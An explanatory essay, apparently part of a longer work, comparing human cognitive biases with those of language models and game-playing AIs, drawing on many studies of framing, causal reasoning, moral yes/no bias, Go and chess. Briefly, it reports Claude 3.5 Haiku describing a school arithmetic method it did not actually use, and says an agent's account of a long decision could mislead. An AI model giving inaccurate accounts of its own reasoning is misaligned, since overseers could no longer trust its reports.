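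They recorded the activity inside each network while it processed pairs of prompts, and trained a simple classifier called a linear probe to tell the two types of prompt apart. Their first probe was over 99% accurate, but only because it detected an instruction to think carefully that appeared in one prompt of each pair. They then gave both prompts similar instructions, one recommending a shortcut and the other warning against it. The new probes were 97.8% accurate on average. A probe trained on one model did no better than chance on the other.

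Huang and colleagues also subtracted the pattern they had found from the network's activity while it answered, which reduced biased answers by 26–32%. But subtracting random patterns also reduced them, and the learned patterns did only 1.6% better. The probes may also have detected the advice in the prompt rather than the bias. So the study does not yet locate human biases inside a model. If its results hold up, two models with the same outward bias may represent it differently, and an inspection method built for one would have to be rebuilt for the other.

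### Newer models and memorised problems

The case for inheritance looks weaker in newer models. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave 30 of Malberg and colleagues' tests to seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and collected 12,350 answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores again indicate a bias in the same direction as people's, anchoring averaged 0.16 and was positive in all seven models. A framing effect occurs when equivalent descriptions, such as "90% survive" and "10% die", lead to different choices. Framing scores averaged −0.34, so the wording changed the models' choices, but on average in the opposite direction from people's.

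Results for loss aversion, confirmation bias and the tendency to persist with a failing project also leaned in the opposite direction to the human bias in every model. With just five tests per bias, however, only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. Longer reasoning, up to the few thousand tokens the models used, did not reliably reduce any of the biases. If these results are typical, someone who expected models to share human biases would correctly predict that an anchor pulls a model's estimate towards it, but would get the direction of a framing effect wrong.

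*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) found that the latest models no longer made the errors on classic bias tests that earlier studies had reported. The models may no longer have these human biases, or they may have learned the answers from their training text, since the classic problems and their solutions appear in many books and web pages.

To separate these explanations, Avena and colleagues tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 0.96 on 50 standard probability exercises and 0.59 on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition, which the researchers had reworded wherever the source was well known. The best score on the misleading problems was 0.84. In a direct comparison, models did almost perfectly on most classic paradoxes, but their performance fell by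 over 20% on average when a new story disguised the same mathematics.

A disguised version of the Monty Hall problem shows what can happen when a model relies on memory. In the original problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that doesn't have it and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In the altered version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two. The sheep revealed is the one the contestant doesn't want.

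The right choice is to stay, but several models answered "switch". If the contestant first picked the wanted sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, the host would have revealed the ordinary sheep only half the time. The contestant can't have picked the ordinary sheep, because it was behind the opened door. The odds that the contestant already has the wanted sheep are therefore 1 to ½, a probability of two thirds.

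### Social biases across generations

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that many social biases have persisted or worsened as models have advanced. In one of their examples, models described African Americans positively when asked directly. But when the only clue to a speaker's race was their use of African American English, several models were more likely to assign the speaker to a lower-status job or recommend a conviction.

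Some of the evidence comes from older models. According to *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), GPT-3 showed significant explicit bias in all 12 cases tested and GPT-4o in only one, while implicit bias in the models' decisions increased. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), the explicit bias of two small Llama models fell during training meant to align them with human preferences, but their implicit bias stayed about the same. The review of earlier work in *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) describes the same difference between explicit and implicit bias.

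Newer models can pass the classic problems while their covert social biases persist or grow. Classic problems and direct questions about race have a recognisable form and a known answer, so training can easily reward the right response. A decision about a speaker of a particular dialect has no such recognisable form, so associations learned from human text can still influence it. When Avena and colleagues disguised probability problems to remove their recognisable form, models performed worse on those too.

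It is less certain that social biases grow with each generation of models than that they persist. Marin-Llobet and colleagues wrote a commentary and did not run a new experiment, and the comparison above ends with GPT-4o. Some types of bias also may not grow. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, compared models up to the GPT-4 generation and found that more advanced ones gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly, while Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions about preferences. Bini and colleagues suspect that human feedback made the answers about preferences more human-like and that more data and computing power made the answers about beliefs more rational, but they did not test this.

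### What a test with unfamiliar problems must control for

A new story can make a problem harder as well as less familiar, which is why Avena and colleagues left one disguised paradox out of their comparison. Testers could measure the added difficulty by disguising ordinary exercises in the same way. For example, if accuracy fell from 98% to 76% on classic problems and from 96% to 90% on ordinary ones, the harder story could account for about 6 of the 22 percentage points lost on the classic problems, and the loss of a familiar form for about 16.

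Some of the stronger models recognised the original problems despite the rewording, so the measured drop may understate how much they rely on memory. Problems with a reversed answer, such as the one with the sheep, help because a model that repeats the memorised solution gets them wrong. Published tests also become less useful over time. Malberg and colleagues' benchmark has been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on it.

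Researchers also need to give the same unfamiliar problems to people. Avena and colleagues tested no people, so their scores cannot show whether the models failed where people fail. Someone who had memorised the Monty Hall solution might also say "switch". An error on a new problem may be an inherited bias only if people tend to make it too. If they don't, the catalogue of known human biases would not have predicted it.

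## Errors and strategies of language models that people do not share

A machine-specific bias is a systematic error that an AI system makes and people given the same task do not. Language models learn from human text, so of all AI systems they have the most reason to resemble people. If they still have machine-specific biases, Armstrong's second premise holds even for them.

### Two causes of one effect

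A lawn may be wet in the morning because it rained or because a sprinkler ran on a timer. Finding the lawn wet makes both causes more likely. Learning that the sprinkler ran then makes rain less likely, since the sprinkler already accounts for the water. Psychologists call this explaining away. Before anyone looks at the lawn, learning that the sprinkler ran should not change their estimate of rain, because the two causes are independent. People often explain away too little, and they often let one cause change their estimate of the other when they know nothing about the effect.

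Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 New York University undergraduates on 11 tasks of this form, set in stories about weather, the economy and society. They measured explaining away as how much lower the estimated chance of one cause was, given the effect, when the other cause was present rather than absent. The students' estimates fell by only about 0.1, and most models' estimates fell much further. Most models also correctly treated the two causes as independent, but the students and a minority of models did not.

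This fits Bini and colleagues' finding that advanced models often answer questions about beliefs rationally. But the models also differed from the students in how much they allowed for causes that nobody had mentioned. Dettki and colleagues measured this by fitting a formula to each participant's answers. For the lawn, it would be:

chance of a wet lawn = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^rain × (1 − m₂)^sprinkler

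Here "rain" and "sprinkler" are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The numbers m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the chance that something else, such as dew, wets the lawn. Dettki and colleagues calculated a score by subtracting b from the average of m₁ and m₂. A score near 1 means that each stated cause is almost sufficient to wet the lawn and that other causes almost never do. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1.

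A worked example shows why b matters. Suppose that rain and the sprinkler each occur on half of all nights and each wets the lawn 80% of the time. The chance that it rained is then:

| Chance that something else wets the lawn (b) | Lawn wet, sprinkler off | Lawn wet, sprinkler on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 55% | 45 points |
| 0.2 | 81% | 54% | 27 points |
| 0.5 | 64% | 52% | 12 points |

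A reasoner who ignores dew will be certain that it rained whenever the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off. Where dew is common, the reasoner will often be wrong. A model that considers only the listed causes of a problem could mislead an engineer in the same way. If an alarm has two known causes and the engineer has ruled out one, the model may settle on the other and overlook a fault that isn't in the manual. This habit does no harm in a board game or a textbook exercise, where the stated rules are complete.

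The table also makes the students look less biased. Someone who thinks other causes are common should explain away very little, so the students' small drop could partly be correct reasoning from a different assumption. That assumption would not justify their other error, because rain and the sprinkler remain independent in this formula whatever the value of b.

Neither assumption was clearly wrong in the experiment. The tasks gave no base rates, so they had no correct numerical answers, and the prompts did not say whether to consider unmentioned causes. The results are good evidence that models and people reason differently on these tasks, but whether the models' habit is an error depends on where people use the models.

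The models' unfamiliar habit did not make them hard to predict. When Dettki and colleagues fitted the formula to ten tasks, it predicted the eleventh about as well for several models as for the students, or better. Irrelevant sentences in the prompt weakened explaining away in many models and made them violate independence more often. Asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed under any of these conditions. The students did not see prompts with irrelevant sentences, so it is unclear whether people would have coped better.

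### Inaction and the word "no"

Language models seem to show a clearer machine-specific bias in moral dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, asked models to emulate people's decisions or advise on them. Their first study compared the models' answers to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of a representative US sample of 285 people. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and more often endorsed doing nothing when a moral rule conflicted with the greater good. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules does not explain the preference.

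People also tend to judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful omissions, so the models' preference for inaction exaggerates a human bias. A second study, with 474 participants, found that most models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no", so reversing the question could reverse their advice. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to go ahead with a plan and when asked whether to drop it. In the preprint, Cheung and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was an exception.

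Both biases also appeared in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from the discussion site Reddit. The fourth study compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and traced both biases to the fine-tuning. This matters for premise 2 because a model can acquire a bias that the human text it was trained on would not have given it. Fine-tuning can also strengthen a human tendency so much that someone who expects human behaviour will mispredict the model's answers.

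But a "no" can have several causes. If a prompt ends "Do you approve? Answer yes or no", a model that answers "no" may be rejecting the proposal, favoring the word "no" or favoring the option printed last. Haonan Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated these effects with 1.35 million trials on ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, some of them tested at several levels of reasoning.

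Huang presented each of 20 dilemmas in many equivalent forms. Some asked whether the model approved and others whether it opposed, and either "yes" or "no" could come first. On the resulting scale, a model that always said "no" would score −1, and a model whose verdict never depended on the form of the question would score 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, and Huang's figures imply a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average, −0.70, measures the model's bias toward the word "no" regardless of order. Half the difference, −0.21, measures its bias toward whichever option came second.

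A preference for the word "no" could actually reflect a preference for rejecting proposals. To separate the two, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant which verdict. Sonnet 4.5 then showed no measurable tendency to reject proposals: its preference between affirming and rejecting was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Its biases were therefore toward a particular word and a particular position on the page.

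GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had the opposite problem. It scored only −0.08 on the yes/no questions, but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. It leaned towards approving when the question asked about approval and towards opposing when it asked about opposition. A yes/no test can miss this pull if a pull towards the word "no" cancels it out. The affirmative pull remained in all fifteen combinations of labels and reasoning effort that Huang tried, although it fell to 0.22 at the highest effort.

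Huang's results cast doubt on the single bias towards refusal that a forecaster might have expected language models to share after Cheung and colleagues' study. At least some of the apparent refusals come from the form of the answer, and the mixture of effects differs between models with no clear trend by size or release date. Because Huang tested different models from Cheung and colleagues, the results cannot establish which effect produced the earlier "no" answers. They also do not test the preference for inaction, because Huang scored answers by whether they followed a moral rule or a cost–benefit calculation, and either could require action.

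Reasoning greatly reduced bias in some models, bringing Sonnet 4.5's yes/no score 0.70 closer to zero. The form of the question mattered mainly when a model was nearly undecided. A model that clearly favoured one course usually gave the same verdict in every form, so a test of easy dilemmas would have found little bias in any model.

### Models that disagree with each other

The models' preference for inaction may depend on the dilemmas they are given. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave three of OpenAI's models 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. The models intervened in 64% of cases and people in 52%. This is the reverse of what Cheung and colleagues found, even though Engel and colleagues counted every refusal to decide as not intervening.

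The averages also hide large differences on individual dilemmas, and people and models answered few of them similarly. But some of the human answers came from a website that offers trolley problems as entertainment, and its visitors may not be typical of the public. The two studies also used different dilemmas and models. It is therefore safest not to treat either "models avoid acting" or "models sacrifice the few" as a general rule.

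A later version of the study added models from four other companies. The economist Alvin Roth (2026) reports in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to human answers, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo strongly favoured saving the greater number. The models also responded differently to instructions about which moral principle to apply. GPT-4 essentially ignored an instruction never to trade one life against others, but o3-mini followed it faithfully. Of the four added models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the most responsive to such instructions.

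*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models did not react as people did to small rewordings that changed a question's meaning, and that models could differ substantially from one another. For Armstrong's argument, this means there may be no general list of AI biases to compare with the human one. Someone who had carefully studied one model's moral judgements would still have to test the next model.

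### A bias or a quirk of the test

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' morals could not be upheld. A tester who used only one set of labels would have mistaken the effect of the labels for a moral view.

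A machine-specific bias should persist when testers change how a problem is presented but not the problem itself. They can reverse the order of the options, rename them, reword the question and let the model answer in its own words. If the error disappears when "Case 1" becomes "(A)", it comes from that form of question. The way the model judges is a more probable cause if the error persists across forms and on new problems.

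Free-form answers are practical as well as informative. Huang collected models' free-form answers about what they would do, and two other models classified the decisions. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. The results also correlated well with the models' numerical ratings of each course of action, typically at 0.87.

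A persistent answer counts as a machine-specific bias only if it is also an error that people don't make. Luna's tendency to answer affirmatively is an error, since a model should not both approve of and oppose the same course of action. It is a good candidate for a machine-specific bias, but Huang did not ask people the neutral-label questions. Cheung and colleagues did compare people with models and found that people did not share the models' bias towards "no", but they did not separate the effect of the word from the effects of its position and meaning.

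A quirk of the test can still cause errors in real use. Companies use models to screen content and grade other models' work, often with a forced choice between "yes" and "no" or "pass" and "fail". A model biased toward the word "no" will make systematic mistakes in these jobs, even if its moral views are stable. Testers should remove the quirk to measure a model's values, but use the job's own question format to predict how the model will behave in that job.

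### Similar choices from different ways of learning

A model can also match people's average behaviour through a different process. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had 110 people and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between two options with unknown payoffs. Each person or model played one of four such games for 100 rounds and saw after every round what both options had paid.

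In one game, option A always gave 0 points. Option B gave 1 point nine times out of ten and took away 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points a round. People chose B 71% of the time, as if they gave the rare loss too little weight. The models chose B even more often. Some models received the history only as earlier messages in a chat, and others received a complete list of past results before every choice.

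| Player | Chose B in this game | Chose whichever option had just paid more, average of all four games |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 67% |
| Gemini, full list | 74% | 84% |
| Gemini, chat | 85% | 91% |
| GPT, full list | 90% | 82% |
| GPT, chat | 82% | 78% |

The models may have favoured B because it pays more than A in nine rounds out of ten, as the last column shows. A player who always chooses whichever option paid more in the last round will choose B about 90% of the time. A very short memory could therefore explain the preference without any misjudgement of rare events.

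People who had just chosen A were more likely to switch to B after B's rare loss of 10 points (58%) than after B had won a point (48%). They were most willing to choose B three rounds after the loss and became warier later, as though they thought another loss was due. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to a search for patterns in a random sequence. The models avoided B immediately after a loss, but one round later they had almost entirely stopped reacting to it.

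Because the averages are similar, someone who expected the models to behave like people would predict the share of B choices fairly well, but would be wrong about what a model would do immediately after a loss. Knowing the last-result rule could make many of the models' choices easier to predict than people's. In a game where the two options never paid out together, both models in the chat format followed that rule every time, while people followed it 58% of the time.

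The rule did not hold in another game, where A always gave 0 points and B usually lost one but occasionally won 10. GPT-4o mini in the chat format matched the first rule in only 56% of choices. A different rule, which keeps the current option after a gain and otherwise switches, matched 92%. Gains were rare in that game, so the model mostly alternated between the options. When the same model received the full list of results instead, its choices matched this second rule only 44% of the time. Its method of learning therefore depended partly on how it received the history, and a tester who used only one format would have described the wrong strategy for the other.

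### How people and models play against an opponent

Both of those models date from 2024, and newer ones can use far more of their experience. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four models at repeated rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple bots, whose patterns an observant player could exploit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner, but people eventually reached similar win rates. The open model GPT OSS 120B got worse as its games went on.

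Wang and colleagues compared players' strategies as well as their scores. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and improves programs, to search for short programs that could predict each player's next move. The best simple programs for people and for models had the same two parts: one learned which moves had worked, and the other predicted the opponent's moves.

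The programs differed in how they predicted the opponent's next move. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models counted what the opponent played after each previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 used an even larger table. Suppose an opponent always goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It plays each move a third of the time, so overall counts don't help predict its next move, but a table of what follows each move soon predicts it exactly. The program for people could still learn some of this pattern from its record of which moves had done well.

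The program for people predicted the models' moves significantly worse than the models' own programs did, even after the researchers refitted its numbers to each model. The models' programs were also worse at predicting people. The three stronger models resembled one another much more closely. This mismatch between people and models is better evidence for premise 2 than a difference in win rates, because a player could win more often by using the human strategy faster or more accurately.

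The programs for people, for both Gemini models and for GPT OSS 120B also shared a tendency to repeat the player's own last move. The programs describe average behaviour and may not match what happens inside a brain or a network. An expert human player might also keep a larger table than the average person, so the models' strategy may be unusual for people but not impossible.

The two studies of repeated choice suggest that models do not differ from people in a consistent direction. The small 2024 models mostly used less of their experience than people did, while the stronger models in Wang and colleagues' study used more. The games were too different for a direct comparison, but a forecaster who had learned to expect language models to have short memories would have been badly wrong about GPT 5.1.

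### Adding 36 and 59

Several explanations can fit the same behaviour, so it helps to look inside a network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One produced a rough estimate of the sum, and the other worked out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. But when asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method children learn at school of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

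Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding during training. An interviewer who relied on the model's explanation would have concluded that it used a human procedure.

The parallel method gave the right answer, so it is a heuristic of the machine's own, but not a bias. If its rough estimate were too high, though, it might give 105, which has the correct last digit but is too high by exactly ten. A person who forgot to carry the 1 would get 85, not 105. A tester who knew the method would therefore know which wrong answers to look for.

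Finding such methods is slow. In 2025, researchers needed a few hours to understand the computation behind a prompt of tens of words. Anthropic's technique captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it showed may have come from the tools rather than the model. A long decision by an AI agent would involve far more computation than a two-digit sum, and the agent's account of it could be just as misleading.

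## Whether machine shortcuts are better or worse optimised than human ones

An unfamiliar shortcut, such as the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, can be as good as a human one, and perhaps better. If AI shortcuts were always better, Armstrong would have less reason to worry, because an AI that made few errors would behave much like an idealised agent.

### What "better optimised" means

Judging whether one shortcut is better optimised than another requires specifying the measure of success, the process that shaped each shortcut, and the situations in which they have to work.

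The measure matters because an inaccurate shortcut can still serve its purpose. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and staying put when there is a predator does harm equivalent to losing 1,000. The animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000, even if 99 of every 100 escapes are false alarms. It looks badly biased when judged by accuracy, but running is sensible if the aim is to survive.

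Three processes produce most of the shortcuts in people and in today's AI systems:

| Process | Measure | How it improves shortcuts | Situations it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Surviving descendants | Random genetic changes spread if their carriers leave more descendants | Those in which ancestors lived |
| Learning over a lifetime | Rewards such as food, relief from pain and approval | One brain changes with experience | Those a person has met or heard about |
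| Gradient-based training | A score that developers choose | Small changes to a network's numbers, each in the direction that improves the score | The training distribution |

Gradient-based training calculates which small change to each adjustable number in a network would improve the score, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. Each trial in natural selection provides much less guidance, because an animal leaves more or fewer descendants and nothing indicates which of its genes made the difference. People learn from far fewer examples than networks need, but they start with a brain that selection has already shaped.

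No optimisation process guarantees good results in new situations. A taste for sugar helped people when sweet food was scarce, but leads them to overeat now that it is plentiful. A network is similarly adapted to its training distribution, the range of situations on which developers trained it. Machines should therefore do best where developers can score results exactly and provide almost unlimited practice, and worst where the score omits something important or the situation is new.

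### Better shortcuts in chess and Go

Winning is the measure of success in chess for both people and machines. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network nevertheless came to represent many human chess concepts.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior lines it had considered, and searched for a pattern of network activity that was stronger throughout the preferred line. They kept a pattern only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero improved on unseen positions after studying examples of it, and if the pattern was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's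 games than from human ones.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. Together they found AlphaZero's continuation in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts and got worse on 2.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the black king, then moved the bishop to the same square. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Chess players usually value a queen at 9 points and the other two pieces at 6 together, so by that rule of thumb the trade was bad. Here the trade left White with the better position, but White would have had a losing position without the provoked pawn move.

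The study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other puzzles. An answer counted as "correct" only if it matched AlphaZero's, and the lesson may have encouraged the players to look for odd moves in general. The evidence that AlphaZero's choices were better is its playing strength, not this experiment. The experiment does suggest that people can learn some of a machine's unfamiliar shortcuts.

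Professional Go players seem to have done this on a larger scale. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Professionals used to simplify the position early by settling local fights. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly a single move could affect several groups of stones and contested areas at once. In professional games, this figure was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007 and rose after 2008, as Go programs improved. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, after AlphaGo beat a top professional, and has stayed high since.

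But professional Go players may not benefit from the new style as much as machines do. Cerioli and colleagues found that human error rates climb late in the middle game as fights accumulate, while Go programs' error rates seem to stay low. Settling fights early may have been a good shortcut for a brain that can follow only a few of them but a poor one for a program that can follow many, as bounded optimality would suggest.

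### Choosing experiments

Board games have exact scores and fixed rules. Research is messier, and the latest models now do well at one part of it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end AI chip. The main result is a ratio:

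compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it

A model has a multiplier of 2 if it takes 10 hours to reach a score that the expert reaches in 20. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 relative to the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

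Even so, the experts had some better habits. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. An agent can evidently do well despite this weakness when its other choices are good and the scoring has little noise, as it was designed to here.

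Results may be worse where the score is hidden. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the tasks, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and 0.54 probably understates the model because the experts it was compared with could see their scores.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored models' research proposals by how closely they matched what research communities published the following year. The proposals matched in broad direction, but much less closely in their concrete approaches. However,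 because the scores depend on resemblance to human researchers' work, a proposal that was better than anything they published would also score lower.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learns by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search through possible continuations refines both. Cheon (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다*, reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, and that he had a two-stone head start.

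Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had already found another way for a much weaker player to win. They trained a program purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program loses to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

A Go player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, and KataGo responds to the danger too late to save it. Human experts can use the same attack without a computer's help. Because novices can learn to defend against it, the failure is a good candidate for a machine-specific bias.

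Fixing the fault proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. The new version defended well against the original attack, but a retrained attacker used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which searched 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers. The last attacker still won 42% of games at the same amount of search, after using about a quarter as much computation as the defender.
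- They built a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too.

People who learn to handle one ring can easily handle others, but the programs seem to have learned something narrower from each set of examples. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, the attack also works on several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the weakness. A program that faces only opponents that evaluate positions exactly as it does may never explore the positions in which it misjudges a group.

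KataGo's shortcuts are thus extremely well optimised for beating players like itself in the positions such games produce, but poorly optimised against an opponent looking for its mistakes. The attacks date from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has continued to train since, so its present weaknesses may be different.

### Strange intelligence

A human who can beat a Go professional can also see when a ring of stones is in danger. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people should not expect such abilities to occur together in a machine. They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" because people know its pattern of strengths and weaknesses. An AI has "strange intelligence" if it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single domain.

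One definition of intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any single score for overall intelligence is partly arbitrary. In people, a good result on an IQ test may go with other abilities, but that correlation comes from one species with one type of brain and is no reason to expect the same of a machine that passes the test.

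Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, show why a machine can match people on ordinary cases yet fail on easy ones. Researchers can completely change the label a classifier gives a picture by altering the picture too slightly for anyone to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to features that people cannot see. Those features lead to the same answers as human vision on ordinary pictures but not on altered ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, so a bizarre mistake does not prove that a system is unintelligent.

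TasteVal supports part of this view. A model's multipliers on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude, even though all the tasks were AI research. But the average multiplier closely tracked an index of general capability built from other tests. A model that is stronger overall will therefore probably beat a weaker model at the next task, but it is much harder to infer from its past successes whether it will beat people at that task.

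### The argument that optimisation removes biases

Some people expect these uneven results to be temporary. They argue that biases harm the agent that has them, so a sufficiently capable agent will lose them. Decision theorists have a standard example of this harm.

Suppose an AI agent uses a simple rule to choose which server to rent. It takes the faster server unless the speeds differ by less than 10, in which case it takes the more reliable one.

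| Server | Speed | Share of time it is working |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 97% |
| B | 94 | 98% |
| C | 88 | 99% |

The agent prefers B to A because their speeds are close and B is more reliable. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But it prefers A to C, because A is faster by 12. If the agent will pay $1 for each improvement, a trader can run a money pump by moving it from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. The agent then has the server it started with and $3 less, and it loses another $3 each time the trader repeats the cycle.

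An agent avoids this trap if its preferences form a consistent ranking. If its choices between gambles also meet a few further consistency conditions, it acts as though it were maximising expected utility. Training that rewards profit and competition from rivals who don't lose money in this way should therefore both push an agent towards the idealised agent's behaviour. Armstrong's worry would then apply only to AI systems that did not yet behave like that.

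A capable AI that could read and rewrite its source code might also remove its own shortcuts. A commenter on *Biased AI heuistics* pointed out that people recognise and correct some of their own biases even though they can do neither.

The money pump is a weaker threat than it seems, because it requires someone to offer the right trades in the right order. The agent could also stop the loss by refusing to pay for anything it had already given up, though it would still choose inconsistently between servers whenever it compared them in separate pairs. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Dettki and colleagues' study, the models that gave too little weight to unmentioned causes could have perfectly consistent beliefs and still lose bets wherever such causes were common.

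### Why some biases would remain

Removing a bias takes computation. The agent that rents servers could rule out cycles by giving each server a single overall score, but it would then have to decide how much speed is worth a point of reliability, which its current rule lets it skip. Suppose this scoring costs one cent per choice, and a trader takes $3 from the agent once every 1,000 choices. Over those 1,000 choices, the correction costs $10 and saves $3, so an agent with limited resources is better off keeping the bias.

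According to *Iterated adversarial training*, one attack on a Go program won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, even after nine rounds of defensive training. The attack won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions, or eight times as many. More thinking may also improve research habits. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed conditions for abandoning an experiment. It used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently but cost 53% more, and the uncertainty range for the efficiency gain included no improvement.

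Training also corrects only the errors that lower the score. Suppose dangerous rings arise in one self-play game in 100,000, and a Go program always loses when they do. Learning to handle them would raise its win rate by 0.001 percentage points. If that also made the network slightly worse at common positions and lowered its win rate there by 0.01 points, training would tend to leave the fault alone. An opponent who knew about the fault could then create a ring in every game. An AI that rewrites itself faces a similar difficulty, because it has to notice an error before it can remove it, and it may check its work with the same faulty judgement.

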